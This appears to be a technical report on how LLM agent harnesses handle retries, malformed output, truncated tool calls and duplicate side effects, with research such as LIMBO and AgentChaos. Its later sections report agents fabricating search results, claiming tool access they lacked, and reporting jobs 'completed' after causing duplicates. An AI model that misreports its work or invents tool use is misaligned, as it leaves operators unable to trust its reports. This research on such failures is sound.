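Retries multiply if several layers of software each make their own. Suppose the provider's client library makes four attempts for every request it receives, the harness calls the library up to four times, and a job scheduler runs the harness's step up to four times. One model call can then turn into

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

requests. Default settings can get a developer halfway there. Anthropic's library retries twice by default, which makes three attempts. A harness that wraps it in ten retries of its own can send 33 requests. The model may add yet another layer if it responds to a failed subagent by starting a new one. OpenAI's advice is to switch off the library's retries or include them in the application's limit, and to cap the total time as well as the number of attempts.

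The full 64 requests occur only if every attempt fails, so retries add the most load when the service is least able to handle it. The extra load can keep a service overloaded after the original cause has gone. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A brief fault makes some of them fail, and clients retry each failed request up to three times, which pushes the total above 100. The overloaded service then wastes part of its capacity on answers that it finishes after clients have stopped waiting for them.

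Say the waste reduces useful output to 60 requests a second, and let *f* be the share of attempts that fail. An original request is lost only if all four attempts fail, so the service completes 80(1 − *f*⁴) requests a second. That equals 60 when *f* is about 0.71. The load is then

80(1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³) ≈ 205

requests a second. This is more than twice what the service can handle even when it is healthy, so it stays overloaded, and a quarter of the original requests never get an answer. Engineers could have repaired the first fault an hour ago and it would make no difference.

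Researchers in distributed systems call this a metastable failure. A temporary trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger is gone. To end the failure, someone has to reduce the load or add a lot of capacity. The May 2026 outage of Microsoft's OpenAI service seems to fit this pattern, since repeated requests overloaded the service again as it recovered.

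Exponential backoff delays retries but doesn't reduce their number unless clients eventually give up. A retry budget reduces the number by limiting retries to a share of new requests. With a budget of 10%, the load in the example could not rise above 88 requests a second, which the service can handle, so the overload would clear once the service had worked through its backlog. The budget has to cover all the shop's agents together, because a hundred agents with a fixed allowance of ten retries each could still send a thousand.

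This problem is probably harder to recover from with agents than with chat. An unattended agent can keep retrying all night, whereas a person who sees an error a few times stops trying, which takes load off the service.

### Claude Code's retry policy

As of October 2026, Claude Code retries a temporary failure up to ten times by default, with exponential backoff, and the user can raise this limit to 15. The policy covers overloads, server errors, timeouts and short-lived rate limits that occur before the answer begins. If the stream breaks after a complete tool call has arrived, Claude Code keeps the call instead of resending the request, because a second answer could repeat the action.

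A harness that starts with a one-second wait, doubles it each time and never waits more than 32 seconds uses up ten retries in just over three minutes. But the median incident on Anthropic's API in Chu and colleagues' data lasted about 46 minutes. Claude Code therefore has a separate setting for unattended jobs, which Anthropic recommends for uses such as automated software tests. With this setting, Claude Code retries 429 and 529 capacity errors indefinitely, and other temporary errors up to 300 times over about three hours.

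Earlier versions of Claude Code confused refusals worth retrying with those that were not. Before version 2.1.239, the unattended setting also retried indefinitely when the user had reached a spending limit or run out of credit. It now stops immediately in most such cases. Before version 2.1.199, a subscriber's session gave up at the first short throttle unrelated to the plan's allowance, although a brief wait would have been enough. Claude Code recognizes these throttles because they lack the headers that accompany a real plan limit. The unattended setting now also respects a header that servers can use to mark a 429 or 529 as not worth retrying.

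Indefinite retries make sense for a software test that has to finish eventually and changes nothing outside its own machine. They are riskier for the refund agent, because a retry might succeed at three in the morning and the agent would then resume a plan from the previous afternoon. Such an agent needs a deadline for the whole job, after which the harness stops retrying and passes the case to staff.

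### Resuming after a long wait

A model receives the same history after an eight-hour wait as after an eight-second one. Unless the harness adds the time, nothing in the request shows that the agent's information is old.

Suppose the agent looks up the lamp order at 9 a.m., hits a usage limit and resumes at 5 p.m. In the meantime, the customer has phoned and an employee has refunded the $85. The history still contains the morning's order record, which shows no refund, so the agent issues a second one. An idempotency key doesn't prevent this because the employee's refund was a separate request with a different key. The harness should look up the order again before it lets the refund through. It should also tell the model how long the pause lasted, preferably in a message at the end of the history, where it doesn't interfere with caching.

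Providers keep cached text for only a limited time, so the first request after a long pause probably counts in full. Claude Code can wait in an open session and continue a task shortly after an allowance resets. If all of the shop's agents resume the moment it resets, they can hit the rate limit or the ramp limit, so it would help to stagger the restarts when there are many agents.

Logins can expire during the wait too. Claude Code normally renews a saved login automatically. If the login service rejects the renewal, Claude Code deletes the saved credentials, and every later model request stops on the user's machine until someone logs in again, so retrying doesn't help. For automated jobs, Anthropic recommends an API key or a long-lived token. The agent's tools have their own logins, which may expire at different times. The payment service might still accept the refund while the email service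 rejects the message explaining it, so the harness should test all the logins a job needs before it resumes any action it can't undo.

Approvals are harder to handle because nothing marks them as expired. A manager may approve a $240 refund in the morning, and by evening the customer may have accepted a replacement instead. The harness can record each approval with the order, the amount and an expiry time, and request approval again if the order or amount has changed or the time has passed.

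An agent may also resume, or be ready to, before the user has answered a question. Some Claude Code users have to confirm before a request to a Fable model draws on paid usage credits. If nobody answers, the prompt eventually closes and Claude Code ends the turn without sending the request. Before version 2.1.236, if the user was connected from another device, Claude Code instead waited 60 seconds and then continued with the user's default model. This avoided the charge, but the job continued on a model the user hadn't chosen for it.

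## Truncated and malformed model output

After the harness has waited out an overload or a rate limit, the answer it receives may still be unusable. The answer may stop too early, break the required format, or look normal but be wrong. Most of these faults arrive with a successful status code, so the harness has to check both the stop reason and the answer itself.

| Fault | What the harness receives | Stop reason |
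|---|---|---|
| Output limit reached | Text or a tool call that ends early | `max_tokens`, or `length` in OpenAI's format |
| Broken stream | Some finished parts and one unfinished part | None |
| Invalid JSON | A tool call that the parser rejects | Usually `tool_use` |
| Wrong tool name or argument type | Valid JSON that doesn't match any tool's definition | `tool_use` |
| Valid but wrong output | An ordinary tool call or answer | `tool_use` or `end_turn` |
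| Mismatched history | A 400 error on the next request | None, because the model never ran |

### Output that reaches the limit

Generation stops at the output limit even if the model is in the middle of a word, a number or a file path. If the refund agent's email ends mid-sentence, the harness can ask the model to continue. If the response ends inside its only tool call, the harness should discard the call and resend the request with a higher limit, which is safe because no tool has run yet.

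Raising the output limit may not help if the context window is nearly full, because little room is left for output, or if the model has started to repeat itself, because it will fill any allowance. It is reasonable for the harness to retry once with more room, but if that fails, it should hand the case to staff.

The developer's own stop sequence can also cut an answer short. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a classification of agent bugs, gives the example of input text that happens to contain the sequence and ends the response early. If the shop had chosen "END" and a customer complained about a "WEEKEND DELIVERY", the agent's email could stop when it quoted those words. The stop reason would be `stop_sequence`, which normally means that the response ended as intended.

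### A stream that breaks midway

In Anthropic's interface, a response arrives as a series of blocks: the model's reasoning, its text and its tool calls. When the connection drops, Claude Code's next step depends on which blocks have finished, according to Anthropic's error reference:

| What has arrived | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| No finished block | Resends the request, with backoff |
| Finished reasoning only | Resends up to twice in quick succession, then ends the turn |
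| A finished text block or tool call, or the start of one after finished reasoning | Keeps the finished blocks, runs the finished tool calls and does not resend |
| The whole response | Keeps it and carries on as normal |

The third case matters most for side effects. Suppose a response contains calls to issue a refund and send an email, and the stream breaks partway through the email call. A harness that followed Claude Code's rule would issue the refund and drop the unfinished email. It would then send the model the refund's result, and the model could write the email again. Resending the original request instead could lead to a second refund.

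When the partial response contains text but no tool call, Claude Code warns the user in an interactive session that the response may be incomplete, and the user can reply "continue". In an unattended session, it automatically prompts the model to continue, up to three times in a row. Before version 2.1.199, a server error mid-stream made Claude Code discard the partial output and report the whole turn as an error.

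Running the finished calls saves work, but it may carry out only part of a plan. Suppose the customer has asked for a refund instead of a replacement lamp, and the model returns two calls, one to cancel the replacement and a second to refund $85. If the stream breaks between them, the harness cancels the replacement and calls the model again for the next step. If a provider outage broke the stream, that request may fail too, and the customer could spend an hour or more with neither a lamp nor a refund.

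A harness can avoid this by waiting for the complete response before it runs any calls. If the stream breaks, the harness discards the partial response and resends the request. No call can run twice, because none has run yet. Waiting adds some delay, and resending uses tokens for a second answer. The delay adds up for a coding agent that reads dozens of files. The refund agent makes few calls and some of them move money, so it should probably wait.

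Asking the model to continue an unfinished tool call is less reliable than asking it to continue an email. The model might repeat the last few characters or restart the call from the beginning, and the harness would then have to join two pieces of JSON that don't fit together. Discarding the partial call and requesting a whole one is simpler.

### Invalid JSON, wrong names and wrong types

A response can also finish normally and still break the harness's rules. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 much-discussed bug reports, filed up to April 2026, for two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. It found 255 bugs that appear only when the model answers in a particular way.

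Just over half of the 255 involved malformed or unusable output. In 62, the model called a real tool with an argument value the harness didn't expect or couldn't handle. In 49, the response didn't match the template the harness's parser required. Another 12 were empty responses, and 11 had a wrong tool or argument name.

These are counts of complaints, not error rates. Nobody knows how many model calls the users made without trouble, and users who didn't notice a wrong result wouldn't have reported it.

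The same mistake has different effects in different harnesses. When an argument was wrong, LangChain passed the software error up and crashed in 11 of its 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 cases turned into loops of repeated failures. CrewAI tended to display the raw error. In one of its cases, the model left out the name of the coworker to ask, and the user received a message about a "NoneType" object.

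Template errors were far more common in the toolkits than in the coding agents. They made up 23 of LangChain's 47 bugs and 16 of CrewAI's 36, but only 7 of Codex's 82 and 3 of Gemini-CLI's 90. Chen and colleagues suggest that each coding agent's harness and default model are designed around similar formats, whereas toolkit users connect many different models. In the most discussed report, a LangChain user's model replied with a greeting where the parser expected labelled lines for a thought and an action. A harness that switches to another company's model during an outage may also lose the benefit of matching formats.

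The most common fix for bad arguments was to validate the call before running it. Gemini-CLI, for example, now rejects a request to read a file if the path is undefined. For template errors, developers often made the parser more tolerant or added a reminder to the prompt. One LangChain fix strips a "SQLQuery:" label that the model put before a database query.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors during generation. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Before each choice, the provider's software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the valid tokens' probabilities so that they add up to one.

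Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*, and let *A* be the set of tokens that the grammar allows at this point. The software then samples from

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), summed over all *u* in *A*,

for every *t* in *A*, and *q*(*t*) = 0 for every other token.

Suppose the refund agent has just written `"amount": ` and the schema requires a number. The model assigns a 60% probability to a quotation mark (which would begin the text "85 dollars"), 30% to 85 and 10% to 80. The grammar rules out the quotation mark. The remaining options total 40%, so the probability of 85 rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%, and that of 80 rises to 25%.

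The model also can't produce the token that ends the answer until the JSON is complete, so an answer that ends by itself always fits the grammar. If the grammar lists the permitted tool names, the model can't output a tool name that isn't on the list. It also can't leave out a field the grammar marks as required.

Constrained decoding doesn't guarantee a complete answer. The output limit or a broken connection can still cut it off at `{"amount": 8`, which follows the grammar up to that point. The grammar also doesn't force a long string to end, so the model can keep writing inside one until it reaches the limit.

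It also doesn't guarantee correct values. In the example, the agent refunds the wrong amount, $80, a quarter of the time, and the JSON is still valid. A schema can require a number but generally can't require the price of the customer's lamp, so the harness has to check the amount against the order.

Constraints can also make an answer worse. Suppose a customer's lamp arrives without its shade, and the refund tool accepts only two reasons, `damaged` and `missing_parcel`. Without the constraint, the model starts with "missing" 90% of the time, and then continues with "_shade" in 99% of those cases and "_parcel" in 1%. It writes `damaged` the other 10% of the time.

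The grammar allows "missing", since `missing_parcel` starts that way, and then forbids "_shade". The model therefore has to write `missing_parcel`, and it does so in 90% of cases. Without constraints, it would have written that reason only 0.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.01). If the harness had instead let the model write freely and retried until it produced a permitted reason, the result would have been `damaged` about 92% of the time:

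0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 0.92.

The difference arises because the software checks one token at a time and doesn't account for how unlikely the rest of the answer will be. The shop now has a record of a lost parcel and may file a claim against the courier. Adding `other` to the list of reasons would give the model a better option, although it would still have to choose it at the first token.

How much accuracy is lost therefore depends on how much probability the constraints remove. If the model was going to write valid output anyway, they remove almost nothing and the answer stays the same. In the lamp example they removed 99% of the probability at the second step, which would be a good reason to have someone check the result. Chen and colleagues' counts don't separate agents that use constrained decoding from those that don't, so they don't show how much constraints help or hurt in practice.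 To find out, a developer would have to run the same jobs with and without constraints and compare the share of correct values, because comparing the share of valid outputs would overstate the benefit.

### Automatic repair

Some harnesses try to fix broken JSON themselves. Many repairs, such as removing a stray label or a comma after the last field, are harmless because they don't change the values. Repair is dangerous when the end of the call is missing. A typical routine counts the unclosed quotation marks and brackets and closes them. The result is valid JSON, but it may specify a different call from the one the model was generating.

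Suppose an agent that tidies up the shop's server wants to delete a folder of old photographs:

`{"path": "/srv/shop/photos/lamp-returns"}`

The response reaches its output limit after `/srv/shop/photos/`. The repair routine adds a quotation mark and a bracket, so the call now specifies the parent folder, which holds all the shop's photographs. The JSON parses, the path is a string and the folder exists, so the call passes schema validation.

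The path has 29 characters, so an early stop can leave between 1 and 28 of them. Seven of those 28 fragments name a parent folder: `/`, and `/srv`, `/srv/shop` and `/srv/shop/photos`, each of these three with or without a final slash. If every stopping point were equally likely, a quarter of the repaired calls would target a parent folder instead of the intended one. The rest would mostly fail with a message that no such folder exists. A developer who tested the routine a few times could easily see only those harmless failures.

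Database commands have the same weakness. If a command to delete one customer's orders is cut off before the condition that names the customer, it becomes a command to delete every customer's orders.

A call can also lose a whole field. Suppose the shop asks its agent to prepare a message about a product recall and show what it would send:

`{"to": "all_customers", "body": "...", "dry_run": true}`

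Suppose a model writes a call to an email tool, and the last field sets the tool to produce a preview without sending anything. The stream breaks after the body, so that field is lost, and the repair routine closes the bracket. Every remaining value is exactly what the model wrote, but the tool sends by default, so the message goes to every customer.

Marking `dry_run` as required would stop this call, since validation would find the field missing. It would not help with the deleted photographs, where no field is missing. If the tool also previews by default and sends only when the call explicitly requests it, a lost field causes a delay instead of a mass email.

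The harness can catch both accidents before attempting a repair by checking why the response ended. If the stop reason is `max_tokens` or is missing, the end of the last call may be missing too, and the harness should discard that call. If the stop reason is `tool_use` and the JSON has only a superficial defect, repair is much less risky. For tools that only read, such as an order search, a bad repair usually wastes just one call. For deletions, payments and messages, a bad repair can do much more harm than asking the model for a new call.

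### Correct format, wrong content

Some faults pass every format check. Chen and colleagues describe a Gemini-CLI case in which the model used backticks, the marks often placed around code, in its description of a code change. The description was a valid string, but the harness passed it to the command line, which treats text between backticks as a command to run, and the words between them disappeared from the description.

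In other cases the output describes work that never happened. A CrewAI agent returned what looked like web search results without having called its search tool. A Codex agent wrote that it had opened the browser's developer tools and inspected network traffic, although it had no access to those tools. Of the 20 fabrications in the study, 18 produced no error. Such a response would have an ordinary `end_turn` stop reason.

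The harness's log is the best defence here because it records which tools ran. Before the refund agent sends an email promising a refund, the harness can check the log for a successful refund call, which doesn't depend on how convincing the email sounds.

Faults on the provider's side can also corrupt otherwise good output. Anthropic's postmortem of its 2025 incidents describes three bugs. One of them, a routing fault, sent requests to the wrong type of server. It started on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. It grew worse after a routine change on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message misrouted.

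If each request had been routed independently, even the initial 0.8% would have affected about 80% of 200-call jobs at least once (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). Because the routing was sticky, the fault would have affected fewer jobs but affected each one more often.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

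The third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips. It could make a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens drop the most probable one. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Stray Thai characters are easy to notice, but a dropped token may go undetected. If the most probable token in a refund call were 85 and the software dropped it, the model would write the next most likely amount, and the call would still be valid. Constrained decoding wouldn't prevent either error, because the wrong amount is still a number and any text field can contain foreign characters.

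Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. Detection took so long partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which hid the problem from the company's evaluations. An agent can recover from a bad line of code in the same way, but by the time it notices a wrong refund, the money has gone. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A harness could run a similar test on outgoing emails, with exceptions for customers who write in other languages.

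### Injecting faults on purpose

AgentChaos, a tool that Gou Tan and colleagues published in 2026, measures how much damage bad model responses do. It alters responses before they reach the agent, without changing the agent's code. It can apply six kinds of fault to text or tool calls: error messages, timeouts, empty responses, truncation, garbled characters and output in the wrong format. Each fault can occur once, in the first three calls, at random in 30% of calls, or in every call. Some combined faults and tests of fault position bring the total to 65 configurations.

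The researchers tested five agent systems with four models. Four of the systems use several agents that work together on programming, mathematics and knowledge questions. The fifth, Mini-SE, is a single agent that fixes software. The score is the drop in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* reports these drops in percentage points, averaged over the faults:

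| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder passes work from planner to coder to debugger, so a bad plan undermines every later step. In systems of this kind, a single early fault cut the success rate by as much as 84%. The agents in the other three systems debate or revise one another's work and have more chances to correct a mistake.

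In the project page's figures, MapCoder does worst with all four models, but EvoMAC is the most robust of the four systems with Claude and the second worst with the other three models. This contradicts the page's claim that the order of the systems is identical for all four models. The data support a weaker conclusion, that a rigid pipeline is fragile whichever model runs it.

Truncation did the most harm of the six faults in AgentChaos, more than error messages or timeouts, and was also the hardest to diagnose afterwards. Existing diagnostic methods identified it correctly only 4.3% of the time. Real truncation is probably easier to catch if the harness checks the stop reason, because a response that reaches the output limit comes with a stop reason that identifies the problem. AgentChaos's plain truncation seems to leave the stop reason unchanged, since a separate combined fault both shortens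 the text and sets the stop reason to `length`.

The crash faults may be unrealistic too. In a sample record published with the tool, the injected server error is a line of text inside the model's answer, so a client library that retries after a 500 status wouldn't react to it.

The scores also don't indicate how often agents fail in production. According to the project's code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the researchers left out tasks in which the fault never triggered, so the drops apply only to tasks in which it did. If faults triggered in 5% of tasks, MapCoder would lose about 2.4 points overall. Mini-SE lost only 0.87 points, but on a different and much harder set of tasks, so comparing it with the other systems means little. A failed programming exercise also has no lasting effects, so none of these scores measures what happens when a truncated response deletes a folder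 or sends an email.

### A history that no longer matches

A malformed response can make later requests fail even after the harness has handled it. Providers require each tool call in the history to have a matching result. If the harness saves a call without its result, or a result without its call, the provider rejects the next request with a 400 error. Every request after that also fails, because the harness resends the same history each time.

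A long Gemini-CLI session described in Chen and colleagues' study stopped with an error message that the number of tool results didn't equal the number of tool calls. Every further prompt produced the same error, and the user found no way to continue. Many other users reported the same problem. Claude Code has separate error messages for tool results without a matching call and for two calls with the same identifier.

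A history can get into this state if the harness saves a half-finished call from a broken stream, or crashes after a tool has run but before recording the result. It can also happen if compaction removes a call but leaves its result. Retrying or switching providers is unlikely to help.

The harness can fix an unpaired tool call by deleting it or by adding a result for it. Deleting is fine if the call certainly never ran, for example because it was cut off before it was complete. But if the harness crashed while the payment service was processing an $85 refund, deleting the call would remove the only sign that the refund might have gone through. In that case, the harness should keep the call and add a result stating that the outcome is unknown. The provider would also accept a made-up result of "failed", but the model might then issue the refund again.

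## Tool calls whose outcome is unknown

Even without crashing, a harness can lose track of whether a refund went through if it sends a complete, valid tool call to the payment service and gets no response in time.

### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose the broken lamp was part of a $240 order. The harness asks the payment service to refund $85 and stops waiting after 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, in which case the customer has nothing. The service may have paid the $85 and its answer got lost on the way back. Or the request may be sitting in a queue, and the service will pay a minute from now. The harness sees the same timeout in all three cases. (If the lamp had been the whole order, the service would probably reject a second refund, since nothing would be left to return. With $155 left on the order, it has no reason to.)

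An error message doesn't always mean that a tool call had no effect, because a service can move money and then return a 500 error when a later step fails. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, attribute such problems to a separation between the "effect channel", through which an action changes the world, and the "response channel", through which the agent learns about it.

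The agent can next look up the refunds on the order. If the $85 appears, the agent can move on to the email. If it doesn't, the agent still can't be sure that the refund failed, because the request may be waiting in the queue or the look-up may read a copy of the records that is a few minutes out of date.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out where each reaction leads when a look-up finds nothing. Applied to the lamp, the customer ends up with this many refunds:

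| Next step | Refund never ran | Refund still on its way | Refund ran, look-up out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Report the outcome as unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Report the job as finished | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An unprotected retry does no damage if the refund never ran, so a test that checks only the final balance would count it as a good decision. Liu and colleagues accept a retry only if a key protects it, or if there is proof that the original attempt had no effect and can't take effect later.

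### LIMBO's test of nine models

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) of Microsoft measured how agents handle tool calls whose outcome is unknown. Li built LIMBO, a sandbox that simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agent gets an ordinary job, such as charging three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team, and LIMBO disrupts one of its writes. A hidden ledger records every effect, so grading doesn't depend on the agent's own report. A duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it.

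The study covers 25,930 episodes and nine models. Most episodes used a minimal harness, and the others used three production harnesses, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. Four of the twelve fault modes show the main pattern. The percentages are the share of episodes with a duplicate:

| What happens to the write | What the agent receives | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
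| It runs, but the acknowledgement gets lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It runs, but the service reports an error | 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| It runs 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The service receives it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its planned runs. The other fault modes are a timeout and a 500 error on writes that never ran, a late write with a long random delay, a batch that stops halfway, and four faults that the service reports clearly. When the write had never run, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and duplicated something in only 0.6%, so the high rates above don't come from agents that resend everything.

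After a timeout, the frontier models usually first checked what had happened, which kept them from repeating an action when only the acknowledgement was missing. This check fails when the write is still being processed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post, received a timeout, checked the list of posts and published again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt, and the agent reported the job as completed.

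The way the agents waited didn't help. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late write caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using look-ups with a documented lag. They waited for that lag to pass after the error, but the write landed later, so the look-up still didn't show it.

Duplicate rates on late writes ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. On double delivery, all eight models in the table had rates of 74% or 75%, because the service reports success and the agent has nothing to react to. The 74% mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes lack protection against repeats, so a different set of tools would give a different number.

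Surprisingly, frontier models created fewer duplicates when the tool had no look-up. After faults on writes that had taken effect or still would, they created duplicates in 13% of episodes without a look-up, 28% with an up-to-date one and 31% with a lagging one. Agents that couldn't check usually asked the human operator. LIMBO's operator always answers correctly, after 15 simulated minutes, when a 90-second delay is long over. A real employee who checked the same payment screen after one minute could make the same mistake as the agent.

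In the main experiment, the agent gave its final status as "completed" in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate. A shop manager who read only those reports would miss most of the double refunds.

The choice of harness made little difference, with duplicate rates between 26% and 30% for all four. Hidden retries had a large effect when Li added a layer that silently repeated timed-out and failed tool calls up to three times, to imitate common client libraries. Exactly-once success, meaning that every required effect happened once and the task was complete, fell from 72% to 50%. Repeating a model request mainly uses extra tokens, but repeating a refund can pay the customer twice before the timeout error reaches the model.

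Li injected these faults on purpose, so the rates don't show how often real agents pay twice. One author designed the services, the faults and the grading, and the jobs come from only twelve templates. Every job ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 58% to 71% on late writes, and from 12% to 22% on faults that a look-up can resolve. Agents with ordinary instructions may therefore do worse than the table suggests.

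### Why checking first is not enough

Li proves that checking before a retry can't guarantee a single execution unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in flight. For example, if a refund request without an idempotency key times out at 10:00 and a check then finds no refund, the request may have been lost or may still be in flight. If it is still in flight, a retry could issue the refund twice.

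1. In world A, the refund never runs. In world B, it runs after a delay of δ minutes.
2. Suppose the agent always finishes the job in world A within *T* minutes. It can do so only by sending the refund again, so it resends by 10:00 + *T*.
3. Until the delayed refund has gone through and become visible, every look-up gives the same result in both worlds.
4. If δ is longer than *T*, the agent in world B has the same information as the agent in world A when the time comes to resend. It acts only on that information, so it resends in world B as well.
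5. The delayed refund then also goes through, and the customer receives $170.

(Li states the result for δ > *T* + λ, where λ is the lag of the look-ups. That is more cautious than the argument needs.)

For example, if the agent keeps checking for ten minutes before it resends a refund request, but the original spends fifteen minutes in a queue, the customer is refunded twice. Checking for an hour still allows a duplicate if the delay is longer than an hour. The agent could avoid every duplicate by never resending, but then a customer whose original request was lost would never get the money.

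If the payment service guarantees that no request runs more than Δ minutes after it was sent, the agent can wait Δ + λ minutes and then trust the look-up. Few services document such a limit, according to Li, and none of LIMBO's tools do.

### Why one key is enough

An idempotency key makes a limit on delays unnecessary. The second proof in Li's paper assumes that the service executes the request for each key at most once, answers any repeat with the original result, and resumes a partly finished batch where it stopped. The harness then resends the request with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives.

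Every copy of the refund request carries the same key, even if it was stuck in a queue or delivered twice by the network, so at most one copy can move money. The harness keeps retrying until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one copy has moved money by the time it stops. The result is exactly one refund, and the harness never has to determine which of the possible cases occurred.

The proof holds only if the service stores the key for long enough. In RetryBench's simulated contract, the service keeps keys for 24 hours. An agent that stops on Friday because of a usage limit and resumes on Monday would then have no protection, even if it sends the right key. The request's parameters must also stay the same. LIMBO's billing service, which follows the payment company Stripe, rejects a repeated key with different parameters.

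In LIMBO's normal setup, only billing charges and one social network accept keys. Li also tested four models with keys accepted on every write that isn't already safe to repeat. Agents attached a key in 98% of episodes without further prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% on late writes and from 74% to 7% on double delivery.

A further experiment compared keys with waiting. It measured exactly-once success on late writes:

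| Strategy | Write lands after 90 seconds | Write lands after 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% |
| Keys on every write, with a harness that attaches them | 93% | 94% |

Waiting works better than keys when the delay is short and its length is available to the harness. When the delay can be long, even the one-hour rule does worse than keys and takes about 50 simulated minutes per episode instead of 1.5. The exact figures depend on the range of delays Li chose. Neither this comparison nor the test with keys on every write was in the preregistered plan.

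Retries produced duplicates only when the two attempts didn't share a key. In 432 cases, the agent resent a late write with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and the write ran twice both times.

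### Who should choose the key

Other evidence gives less support for leaving keys to the model. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a timed-out call, its valid key and a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key every time. GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the useless key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key".

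*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies agents that write a whole block of code at a time. If the block fails on its third call, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the block and runs it again. In recorded runs on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, 30 of 143 such recoveries did lasting harm, and two thirds of those 30 repeated an earlier action. The failures came from the agents' own code, so the study complements LIMBO, but it covers mostly older or small models and one shopping app.

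They then let a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, choose the keys in 17 episodes and found no detectable reduction in harm. The model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote the code. Keeping the key is easier in LIMBO, where the agent normally repeats a single call that is still in its context. Trofimov and Novikov also cite Rubicon, a study of crash recovery in which agents regenerated the key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

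The harness could instead compute the key from the call's content, such as the order number and the amount. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries. But in 30 episodes it would also have matched writes that the task required. A customer whose order contained two broken $85 lamps is owed two identical refunds, and a key made from the order number and amount would block the second. Mansoor and colleagues add a time period to the content, which separates two refunds on different days. But if the harness crashes and computes the key again in the next period, the retry gets a different key.

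The harness is safer if it creates a random key when it accepts a tool call, saves the key with the call and reuses it for every resend. If the model requests a similar refund while an earlier one is unresolved, the harness can hold the new call until it resolves the earlier one.

None of this works if the receiving service doesn't accept keys, or accepts them without requiring them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) gives an example from ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents. ACP's ordinary web interface requires an idempotency key for operations that change a checkout. Its version for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes the key optional, so a valid request to complete a purchase can arrive without one.

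### What a key leaves unsettled

An idempotency key prevents a second refund, but the agent still needs to know whether the first one went through before it can write to the customer. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested preventing duplicate actions separately from establishing whether an action had happened. Xu recorded 96 model responses for 24 constructed cases, such as updating a ticket, and replayed them through a tool runtime on a single machine. The tests injected ten classes of fault: invalid permissions, crashes at three points around the action, lost or delayed responses, two kinds of failed record-keeping, pauses, repeated delivery and tampering with the evidence log. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two platforms, Windows and Linux.

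The full runtime gives each action a fixed identity, which the target service uses to reject repeats. It also keeps a ledger on disk. After a crash, it queries the target service for the action's outcome, a step known as reconciliation. In 200 trials with a crash after the action or a repeated delivery, the full runtime never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions repeated effects in 117 trials.

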